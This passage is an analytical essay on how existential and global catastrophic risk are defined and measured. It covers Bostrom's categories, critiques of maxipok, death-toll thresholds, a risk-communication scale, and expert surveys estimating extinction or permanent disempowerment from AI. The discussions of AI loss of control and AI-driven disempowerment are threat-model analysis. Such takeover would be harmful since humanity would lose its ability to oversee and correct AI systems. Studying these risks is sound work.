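| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit's prediction holds up well for the general public. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The zebra and sterilisation versions, designed to weaken the focus on death and suffering, support the claim about immediate victims, though the sterilisation effect in the American sample narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminder supports the claim that people neglect the long term.

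The jump in the utopia version suggests that much of the disagreement with Parfit is about facts. Participants in the preliminary study expected the future to be only about as good as the present, and people who expect that have less reason to mourn its loss. But besides reading about a better future, participants in the utopia version read that recovery was guaranteed and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever.

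The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently. In the plain version, that was about a third of the Oxford students. The last column is based on only 65 answers, from people who had named existential risk as their most important cause, so their agreement with Parfit is unsurprising. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues take this as a hint that more careful thought might lead others to the same view, though they call for more research.

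### Whether anyone can measure potential

Nobody can list all of humanity's possible futures, let alone value each one. Bostrom's estimates run from 10¹⁶ lives to 10⁵², and the cut-off for a "drastic" loss of potential is arbitrary. Greaves accepts the arbitrariness and thinks a definition should have it, because the concept is vague in the same way. Bostrom compares existential risk with democracy. A jar of pebbles clearly isn't a democracy, but some governments are hard to classify without a value judgement. Similarly, we can see that extinction would destroy humanity's potential without measuring that potential.

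That reply works for deciding what belongs in the class, but it doesn't help anyone compare preventing a plateau with preventing a pandemic, because that comparison depends on the quantity nobody can measure. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means, which avoids the problem in many cases.

Greaves also notes that her formula uses extinction as the benchmark for how bad a catastrophe must be, but some people don't think extinction would be very bad. They may care only about people who will exist anyway, give priority to preventing suffering, or believe that humans do more harm than good to other species. They would probably still want a word for a permanent global tyranny, but they would need a different benchmark.

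### Whose ideal of the future

The definition has also been criticised for the ideal behind it. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that existing approaches to studying existential risk are not yet fit for purpose and may even increase harm. The unsolved problems they identify include accommodating different values and drafting precise definitions. The version published as a book chapter attributes much of the trouble to a "techno-utopian approach", which holds that failing to realise humanity's full potential value is an existential catastrophe, and that people have an overwhelming moral obligation to prevent it, through exceptional actions if necessary. The chapter classes Bostrom's definitions as techno-utopian and the definitions based on expected value as very similar.

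"Full" overstates Bostrom's position, since he counts only drastic losses, but his use of technological maturity does create a problem. If humanity decided, after long and fair debate, to stop at roughly its present level of technology, and every later generation freely confirmed the decision, humanity would survive without ever reaching maturity. Bostrom defines that outcome as permanent stagnation. Yet nothing would have destroyed humanity's potential, because any generation could have changed course. His subclass therefore includes cases that his definition of existential risk excludes, and it classifies a choice that may be reasonable as a catastrophe.

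Bostrom has a partial answer. He describes maturity as having certain capabilities, which a mature civilisation need not use. He also argues that people are deeply uncertain about what is ultimately valuable, so they should preserve and improve their ability to find out and to act on what they learn. This argument is a good reason to avoid irreversible choices, and many people who dislike visions of space colonies could accept it. It is a weaker reason to insist on reaching maturity, because new technology can close off options as well as open them. Bostrom himself compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, which represents a discovery that makes mass destruction easy and defence infeasible.

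### Futures between the best and the worst

Under maxipok, all outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe count as equally "OK". *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this can lead to harmful decisions. In its example, a world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero. Under maxipok, the better choice is to have this government, even though it would also entrench authoritarian control and make the future 5 per cent less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts.

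The paper separates an action's effect on the chance of avoiding catastrophe from its effect on the value of the future if people do avoid it. Let P be that chance and K that value, with the subscript b for doing nothing and x for taking the action. The total gain is then

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b).

If a good future is worth 100 and extinction 0, greater safety under the world government adds (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1 to the expected value, but the worse future subtracts 1 × (100 − 95) = 5, for a net loss of 4.

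Maxipok would still be a good guide if such cases were rare, as they would be if almost every possible future were either very good or nearly worthless. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this assumption Dichotomy. The paper quotes Bostrom, who acknowledged something close to it when he wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

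One argument for Dichotomy is that any civilisation good enough to survive will gradually find its way to the best kind of society. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the counterexample of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally right and not care, or take steps never to learn it. Another argument is that value has a ceiling which most surviving civilisations would come close to reaching. But the ceiling would have to be low enough for them to reach and still far above the present, and the discussion of s-risks suggests that there is no corresponding limit on how bad a future could be. The remaining argument is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so that anything less is almost worthless. The paper leaves that claim open but notes that different groups may divide up space between them. If only one group used its share in the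 best way, the future's value could fall anywhere between almost nothing and the best possible, in proportion to that group's share.

The paper considers permanent political settlements at least as likely this century as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and the first groups to settle other star systems might be able to hold them against any attacker. These possibilities weaken one defence of maxipok, that smaller improvements fade over the centuries while extinction is permanent. The paper therefore recommends attention to all "grand challenges", which it defines as events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

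*Better Futures*, another Forethought publication, draws a similar distinction between "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and the future would have 10 per cent of the best possible value if it did. The expected value of the future is then 8 per cent of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, while doubling the value of the future given survival would raise it to 16 per cent. In this illustration, Flourishing has more room for improvement, though it may not be easier to improve.

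Readers of *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the 2026 paper, have defended Bostrom's rule. One argues that a rule of thumb can't be false, and that critics should compare its results with those of other rules people might realistically follow. The same reader proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which *most* permanent settlements that lead away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value, and so would count as existential catastrophes anyway. The world government example doesn't refute this weaker form, because it shows only that exceptions are possible.

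Another reader thinks that if very many groups divided up space, their successes and failures would average out. Most futures with survivors would then be about equally good, so preventing extinction before space was divided would again matter most. A third reader argues that the United States, China and Russia might all agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent.

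## Numerical thresholds for a global catastrophe

Several authors have used a number of deaths to set the threshold for the wider category of global catastrophic risk, because people can count deaths, at least roughly, but cannot measure humanity's potential. That category fills four cells of the 2008 grid, and its lower edge is the line between "local" and "global", which readers must judge for themselves.

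In the text around the grid, Bostrom and Cirkovic say a disaster that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small to be a global catastrophe. They count one that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion, such as an influenza pandemic, as large enough. They set no precise cut-off between these levels and see no need for one yet.

The upper figures are a thousand times the lower ones, so a disaster that killed half a million people would not clearly fall inside or outside the category. In both pairs, one death corresponds to $1 million of damage. Bostrom and Cirkovic don't offer this as the value of a life, but anyone who treats the death and damage figures as alternatives accepts that ratio at the boundary.

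Baum leaves out the vague range and reports the definition as at least roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. This makes the category easier to use but changes its meaning. Bostrom and Cirkovic leave open whether a disaster that killed 5 million people is a global catastrophe, but on Baum's reading it is not.

A death toll also doesn't show how far a disaster spread. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes includes the An Shi and Taiping rebellions and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, all of which were in China. These disasters were hardly worldwide, though they arguably affected "a large part" of humanity, since China had a fifth or more of the world's people at those times.

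### A tenth of humanity

In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) instead set the threshold as a share of the population. Their definition, as quoted by Gizmodo, covers events that would kill about a tenth of the world's people "or have a comparable impact". In a world of 8 billion, that is 800 million deaths, 80 times the 2008 figure. Rhodes, Baum and colleagues (2016), in *Resetting the frame*, use almost the same threshold and note that the present generation has never directly experienced such an event. Some forecasting surveys also use the 10 per cent figure.

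The phrase about comparable impact allows for disasters that kill few people, such as a worldwide tyranny, but gives no way to compare them with mass death. The $10 trillion figure from 2008 does quantify economic damage, but it is out of date, because that sum was about a sixth of the world's annual output then and is less than a tenth now.

The table below applies both thresholds to four disasters. *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), an article about the Foundation's report, puts the Black Death at more than 10 per cent of the world's population, the Second World War at about 3 per cent and the 1918 influenza at 2.5 to 5 per cent. Wikipedia's *Global catastrophic risk* gives 10 per cent for the Black Death and 3 to 6 per cent for the influenza, for which other estimates go as low as 1 per cent. The first three death tolls are these shares multiplied by rough world populations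 of 400 million, 2.3 billion and 1.8 billion respectively. For COVID-19, the lower figure is the deaths countries reported to the World Health Organization, and the higher is the organisation's estimate of deaths above the normal number in 2020 and 2021 alone.

| Disaster | Deaths | Share of world population | 10 million deaths? | 10 per cent of humanity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 40 million or more | 10% or more | Yes | Yes |
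| 1918 influenza | About 20 to 110 million | 1–6% | Yes | No |
| Second World War | About 70 million | 3% | Yes | No |
| COVID-19 | About 7 million (reported) or 15 million (estimated) | 0.1–0.2% | Depends on the count | No |

COVID-19 exceeds the 2008 threshold for deaths on only one of the two death counts. It more clearly exceeds the threshold for economic losses, since the International Monetary Fund projected in 2022 that the pandemic would cost nearly $14 trillion in lost output by 2024.

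Only the Black Death passes both thresholds. *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* adds an earlier case, the Plague of Justinian in 541 and 542, which killed 25 to 33 million people, or 13 to 17 per cent of humanity. No twentieth-century disaster came close. Farquhar mentions some evidence that the First World War and the 1918 influenza were a single catastrophe, but together they killed only about 6 per cent of humanity. Whether other disasters pass could depend on whether they are counted as one event or two.

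### Where the two thresholds disagree

The absolute threshold of 10 million and the proportional threshold of a tenth of humanity would be equal only if the world population were 100 million. Above that population, the proportional threshold is higher, and the gap widens as the population grows.

A disaster that killed 500 million people in 1950, when the world population was about 2.5 billion, would have killed 20 per cent of people and easily passed the proportional threshold. The same number of deaths today would be about 6 per cent of the population and fall below the threshold, only because the population has grown.

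An absolute threshold of ten million deaths represents a smaller share of humanity as the population grows. It was about 5 per cent in Justinian's time and is about an eighth of 1 per cent now. The category therefore comes to include events that are smaller setbacks for humanity as a whole.

An absolute threshold seems better for measuring what the victims lose. It also fits Bostrom's assumption that two similar lives have twice the value of one, which doesn't depend on how many other people survive. A proportional threshold seems better for judging whether civilisation can recover, because the survivors have to keep farms, hospitals and governments running.

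Even for that purpose, 10 per cent is a crude measure because it doesn't account for where the deaths occur. A disaster confined to India could reach the threshold by killing a little over half the people there, while institutions elsewhere stayed intact. Wikipedia describes the Black Death as local in scope and the 1918 influenza as global but less severe. By that description, the Black Death, the only disaster in the table that passes the 10 per cent threshold, doesn't belong in the grid's global row.

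### A law without a number

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 uses neither kind of threshold. It defines global catastrophic risk, in a section now in the U.S. Code, as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". People could disagree about whether COVID-19 meets this definition, since it disrupted schools, trade and hospitals almost everywhere but civilisation carried on. Some later laws on AI, by contrast, give exact figures for much smaller harms.

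A separate definition, of global catastrophic and existential *threats*, is easier to meet. A threat can qualify if it may cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure", even if the failure would not be worldwide.

The Act defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, as the potential for human extinction. A permanent global tyranny that left people alive would therefore be a global catastrophe under the Act, but not an existential one. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction uses a broader definition, like Bostrom's, that also includes an irreversible end to development.

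Congress required the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on these risks within a year and then every ten years. Each report must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) is the first assessment, produced at a research centre that the RAND Corporation runs for the department. It covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

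Their chapter on definitions describes Bostrom's 2002 grid, but their summary mostly describes harm in words and gives death tolls only for nuclear war, which could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. For asteroids, the summary gives the area affected. An asteroid about 30 metres across could devastate a city and hits Earth about once a century. One of 300 metres could devastate a country and hits about once in 100,000 years, and one of 3,000 metres could devastate the world and hits about once in 10 million years. By the 2008 figures, a 300-metre asteroid that killed 10 million people in one country would already be a global catastrophe.

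The estimates of likelihood are equally uneven. Willis and colleagues put the annual chance of a supervolcanic eruption at 6.7 in 100,000, or about 0.2 per cent over 30 years. They found estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80 per cent. They call the likelihood of an AI-enabled catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and find little empirical evidence for assessing it. They conclude that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably increase further in the coming decade, but their summary gives no cumulative probability, which would have been little more informative than the estimates for nuclear war alone.

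Willis and colleagues also chart risks by the geographic extent of their consequences, which resembles Bostrom's scope, and by the quality of the evidence, where Bostrom uses severity. This suits an agency that has to decide what to do next. They recommend making plans for a risk when the evidence about it is adequate and funding research to reduce the remaining uncertainty. But two hazards with the same reach and equally good evidence can differ greatly in how many people they would kill.

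### From a grid to a single scale

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, try to rank all such risks on one scale that the public, policymakers and experts could share. They start by redrawing Bostrom's chart. Their version leaves out personal and local harms and also imperceptible ones. Severity runs from "endurable" through "killing" to "hellish", and scope now extends beyond future human generations to all life on Earth and then the universe. They describe six classes of risk:

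| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | At least 1 billion people, or around 10 per cent of humanity, die |
| Civilisational collapse | The population falls drastically and survivors have to rebuild from scratch |
| Human extinction | Everyone dies and there are no future generations |
| End of life on Earth | All other species die too, so no new civilisation can evolve here unless life starts again |
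| Astronomical catastrophe | All civilisations in the part of the universe that people could affect are destroyed |
| S-risk | Collective suffering is infinite |

The first row contains two different thresholds. When the Foundation's report appeared in 2016, 1 billion people were about 13 per cent of the world's population of about 7.5 billion. The last row is stricter than the usual definitions of an s-risk because it requires infinite suffering, and none of them do. Turchin and Denkenberger largely leave s-risks out of their analysis, and the scale doesn't rate any.

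They take human extinction as the reference point because they consider the alternatives impossible to measure. By some accounts, for example, ageing is already one of the worst forms of suffering and lost potential. They also think extinction connects the other classes, since smaller catastrophes might lead to it and larger ones include or go beyond it.

Bostrom counts permanent stagnation and a stable world tyranny as existential catastrophes. Because the six classes use extinction as their reference point, they have no clear place for either outcome unless it involves collapse or infinite suffering.

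Turchin and Denkenberger modelled their method on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how dangerous an asteroid or comet is. Richard Binzel proposed the scale, which has five colours and eleven numbered levels. It combines the size of a possible impact with its probability, so a large but unlikely impact can receive the same rating as a smaller, more likely one. The boundaries between ratings therefore run diagonally on a chart of size against probability. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that Cox's criticisms of risk matrices apply to this method. They rate a whole type of disaster, such as all asteroid impacts, whereas the Torino scale rates one object at a time.

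Their own scale has six colours. Each corresponds to a level of response from an earlier classification by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, and all but purple also correspond to a range of probabilities of human extinction in the next 100 years.

| Colour | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
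| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict regulation | Loss of control over AI |
| Purple | Imminent | The whole economy on a war footing | A crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, but larger |

The green, yellow and orange bands each cover a hundredfold range because Turchin and Denkenberger think experts can rarely estimate such probabilities more precisely. They also argue that more precision would seldom change the response, since people would prepare for an asteroid with a 5 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in nearly the same way as for one with a 25 per cent chance. Users may move a risk up a colour if they need to act on it soon.

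### Converting smaller disasters into extinctions

Turchin and Denkenberger place smaller disasters on this scale by estimating how likely they are to lead to something worse. They give any global catastrophe at least a 0.01 probability of causing human extinction, and a collapse of civilisation a 0.1 probability of leading to an existential catastrophe.

They estimate, for example, a chance of about 1 per cent a year that the world's harvest will fall short by a tenth, which could kill 10 per cent of humanity. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such shortfall in a century is

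1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Multiplying by 0.01 gives a 0.63 per cent chance of extinction, which is in the orange band, where Turchin and Denkenberger put this risk. They estimate the chance of a nuclear war that destroys civilisation this century at roughly 10 per cent. Multiplying that by 0.1 gives a 1 per cent chance of extinction, which is also in the orange band.

Because the bands are wide, somewhat different estimates of the initial probability can fall in the same band. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at about 0.1 per cent per century, while the annual figure from Willis and colleagues implies about 0.7 per cent. If every such eruption destroyed civilisation, the factor of 0.1 would reduce these to 0.01 and 0.07 per cent, both in the yellow band.

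The evidence for the factors is thin. Just before proposing the factor of 0.01, Turchin and Denkenberger quote an estimate by Luke Oman, who co-wrote a 2007 study of nuclear winter. Oman estimated the chance that a war putting 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere would leave no human survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. That is 100 to 1,000 times lower than 0.01, and 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than the 0.1 they use for a collapse. With Oman's figures, the 10 per cent chance of nuclear war becomes a 0.0001 to 0.001 per cent chance of extinction. Nuclear war would then be rated green, like an asteroid impact, and the recommended response would change from a Manhattan Project to minor tax incentives.

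Turchin and Denkenberger could reply that Oman estimated the effects of one disaster, while their factors also cover what might follow. A weakened world might suffer a second catastrophe before it recovered from the first. Survivors of a collapse might lack easily mined fuel and ores, face an unstable climate, or no longer trust one another enough to rebuild. These are good reasons to think the long-term danger is greater than Oman's figure, but they don't show that it is a hundred or a thousand times greater.

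History can't settle the question either. Humanity survived the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, but two cases are far too few to test a probability of 1 in 100. The historical record also can't include a disaster that caused human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. Turchin and Denkenberger mention this bias as one reason why probabilities of extinction are hard to interpret.

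The first factor gives a probability of extinction, while the second gives a probability of "existential catastrophe", which could include survivors who never rebuild. The second factor also covers very different collapses. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that about 100 people might be enough for humanity to survive. A collapse that left a few hundred people would surely be more likely to end in extinction than one that left a few hundred million, but both receive a factor of 0.1.

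A bigger problem is that the conversion counts smaller disasters only by their chance of leading to a larger one. Suppose one disaster is certain to kill a billion people, and another has a 2 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion. With a factor of exactly 0.01, the first counts as a 1 per cent chance of extinction, so it ranks below the second. But among people alive now, the first has an expected death toll of 1 billion and the second 160 million. Someone who gives great weight to future generations might still accept this ranking, but the ranking would then depend on the value of those generations, which Turchin and Denkenberger had hoped to avoid measuring.

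## Extinction and catastrophe in AI safety arguments and expert surveys

Bostrom put AI in the top category of his grid in 2002. That category has since appeared in books about AI, a public statement and questionnaires sent to thousands of researchers. Many writers have reduced it to extinction, leaving out futures in which people survive but permanently lose their potential. In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger rated loss of control over AI red on their colour scale, which means at least a 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a century.

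### From the 2002 paper to the extinction statement

In 2002 Bostrom listed ways humanity might suddenly die out, roughly in order of likelihood. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster from all causes below 25 per cent, though he called this a subjective opinion. The figure included outcomes with survivors.

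Some later work on AI draws on Bostrom and his collaborators. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI for the 2008 collection, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, cites his 2008 work for the idea that safe and powerful AI could help prevent other catastrophes. ARCHES also argues that AI could pose an existential risk without being superintelligent, or even as capable as a human.

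Bostrom used the category again in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), calling it "existential catastrophe". While preparing the book, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller polled AI researchers. In their letter to the hundred most cited, printed in their paper *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, they said they would use the results for the book. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) list this poll among the predecessors of their own, much larger surveys.

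Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also uses the term "existential catastrophe". Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six from all causes, and one in ten from AI whose goals conflict with human values. Both estimates include futures in which people survive but lose their potential. Yet *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports the one-in-six estimate as a probability of human extinction, and *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) does the same with the one-in-ten estimate.

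In 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The rest of the sentence, quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), puts this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed the statement. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* lists among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind.

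The phrase "risk of extinction" covers only part of Bostrom's category. The sentence resembles his grid but cites no one, so no borrowing is documented. It also compares dangers from different cells of the grid, since most pandemics and many nuclear wars would leave enough survivors to rebuild. This is consistent, because the signatories asked for the three dangers to get equal priority without claiming that they were equally large.

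Individual estimates have also been repeated without their original wording. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists a figure of 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, directly after a survey's estimate of "extinction risk", though it warns that people mean different things by "doom". According to *An International Agreement*, Amodei was estimating the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which could include a collapse followed by recovery.

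Some warnings about AI refer specifically to human extinction. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this outcome as "the last human drawing the last breath". The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned instead of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. People could survive such a loss of control, but it would still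 be existential in Bostrom's sense if it destroyed most of humanity's potential.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, also quoted by Scripps News, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Hubinger's estimate has a date, but humanity's survival until 2036 wouldn't refute it, because events with a 10 per cent chance usually don't happen. Forecasters normally address this by checking someone's record over many predictions, but nobody has such a record for human extinction.

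### Catastrophe and extinction as forecasting questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on the largest risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part over four months. About half were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were experts, for example on AI, nuclear war or biological risks. They made forecasts alone and then discussed them in groups. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

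The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, which is close to the threshold some authors use for global catastrophic risk. They defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for AI.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) | 2.13% | 12% |
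| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median for extinction is imprecise. Grace and colleagues give it a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.49 to 10 per cent, compared with 0.10 to 0.75 per cent for superforecasters. The median estimate for extinction by AI was 2 per cent among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 per cent among 15 experts on existential risk in general.

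Both groups thought a catastrophe several times more likely than extinction. Dividing the lower row by the upper one suggests that, if AI caused a catastrophe, the chance of extinction would be about 18 per cent for superforecasters and 25 per cent for AI experts. These figures are approximate because a ratio of medians can differ from the typical person's ratio. Turchin and Denkenberger's minimum factor for converting any global catastrophe into extinction was 1 per cent. A higher factor for AI is plausible because a hostile AI might pursue the survivors.

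These definitions are easy to apply, but they don't match the grid exactly. A population of 4,000 would count as extinct in the tournament, although Hanson estimates that far fewer people might be enough for humanity to survive. If AI systems took permanent control and kept 8 billion people alive, neither event in the table would have happened, even if humanity had lost almost all its potential.

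### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asks about both parts of Bostrom's category in its main question, which is how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording resembles Bostrom's 2002 definition, but it refers to a permanent loss of power rather than of potential.

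AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report by Portfolio.

In a more general question, respondents also assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned people to different versions of the extinction question. One version covered only disasters caused by a human inability to control AI, and another, added in 2023, covered only the next 100 years.

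| Year | Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Extremely bad outcome | – | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | Extremely bad outcome | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2022 | Extinction or disempowerment | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| 2022 | The same, through inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| 2023 | Extremely bad outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
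| 2023 | The same, through inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| 2024 | Extinction or disempowerment | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| 2024 | Three versions combined | 1,489 | – | 18.2% | 51% |

The median answer to the main question doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, but this overstates the change in opinion. People tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when only a few more respondents choose the higher figure. The mean rose by two percentage points. With the three versions from 2023 combined, between 46 and 47 per cent of respondents gave at least 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent in 2024.

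The sample has limits too. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were 21 months old when they were published, so they don't reflect anything that happened in AI in 2025 or 2026.

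Portfolio cites a different survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. This is compatible with high estimates of extinction risk, since someone can think a disaster has a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about problems that already exist.

### One number for two outcomes

A single answer to the AI Impacts question doesn't show how much of the probability is for extinction and how much is for disempowerment. Two researchers could both answer 10 per cent but disagree by a factor of nine about the chance of extinction, if one gives extinction 9 per cent and disempowerment 1 per cent and the other gives the reverse.

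Reports often leave out the second outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines about the 2023 results as variations on the claim that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise gives the 14.4 per cent mean as the risk of extinction.

Comparing the 3 per cent from the tournament's AI experts with the 5 per cent from the 2023 survey is not a reliable way to estimate the share for extinction. The tournament had a deadline of 2100, far fewer AI experts and months of discussion, any of which could have contributed to the difference. It would be better to ask the same people about extinction and disempowerment separately, with the same deadline for both.

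"Disempowerment" is also open to interpretation. If a few people used AI to rule everyone else forever, most humans would lose their power, but it is debatable whether the *species* would. If AI systems governed well and people lived better than they do now, humanity might be permanently disempowered without anything terrible happening to anyone. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggests that some respondents may even regard severe disempowerment as good.

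That might help explain an oddity in the 2023 results. The mean estimate was 16.2 per cent for extinction or severe disempowerment but only 9 per cent for "extremely bad" outcomes, even though the former sounds like a kind of extremely bad outcome and so should be no more likely than the whole class. The format may also explain some of this gap, because respondents had to divide 100 per cent between extremely bad outcomes and four other categories. Grace and colleagues emphasise that the medians were close, and think most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined may have involved extinction or disempowerment.

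The version about losing control covers only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, yet 51 per cent of respondents gave it at least a 10 per cent chance, compared with 47 per cent for the broader question. The narrower outcome shouldn't be more probable than the broader one, but different people answered the two versions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine.

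Changes in wording can have much larger effects on the public. Grace and colleagues describe research by the tournament's organisers in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question's wording. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other improbable events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they have more training with numbers. Those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

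*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University answered an adapted version of AI Impacts' question before the event. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, about ten times the median among researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. This is poor evidence of a wider change in opinion, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject and the organisers had added a qualification about "unimpeded" development to the question.

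*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) surveyed 241 AI models on this risk, and their median estimate was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human experts. According to the paper, the models were probably reproducing their training data, including published polls of experts, so their agreement adds almost no independent evidence.

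### Smaller catastrophes and larger probabilities

Surveys also use "catastrophe" for events of very different sizes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about catastrophic outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had more than a 10 per cent chance of such an outcome by 2030 if current practices continued. They judged that five would exceed that level with practical safety measures.

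The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026 about AI risks at two thresholds of harm. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median chance of a catastrophe that killed more than 10 per cent of humanity by 2050 was 1 per cent if AI progress was slow until 2030, and 5 per cent if it was rapid. By 2100, the medians were 2 and 10 per cent.

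| Survey | Outcome | Deadline | Typical expert's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid progress) |
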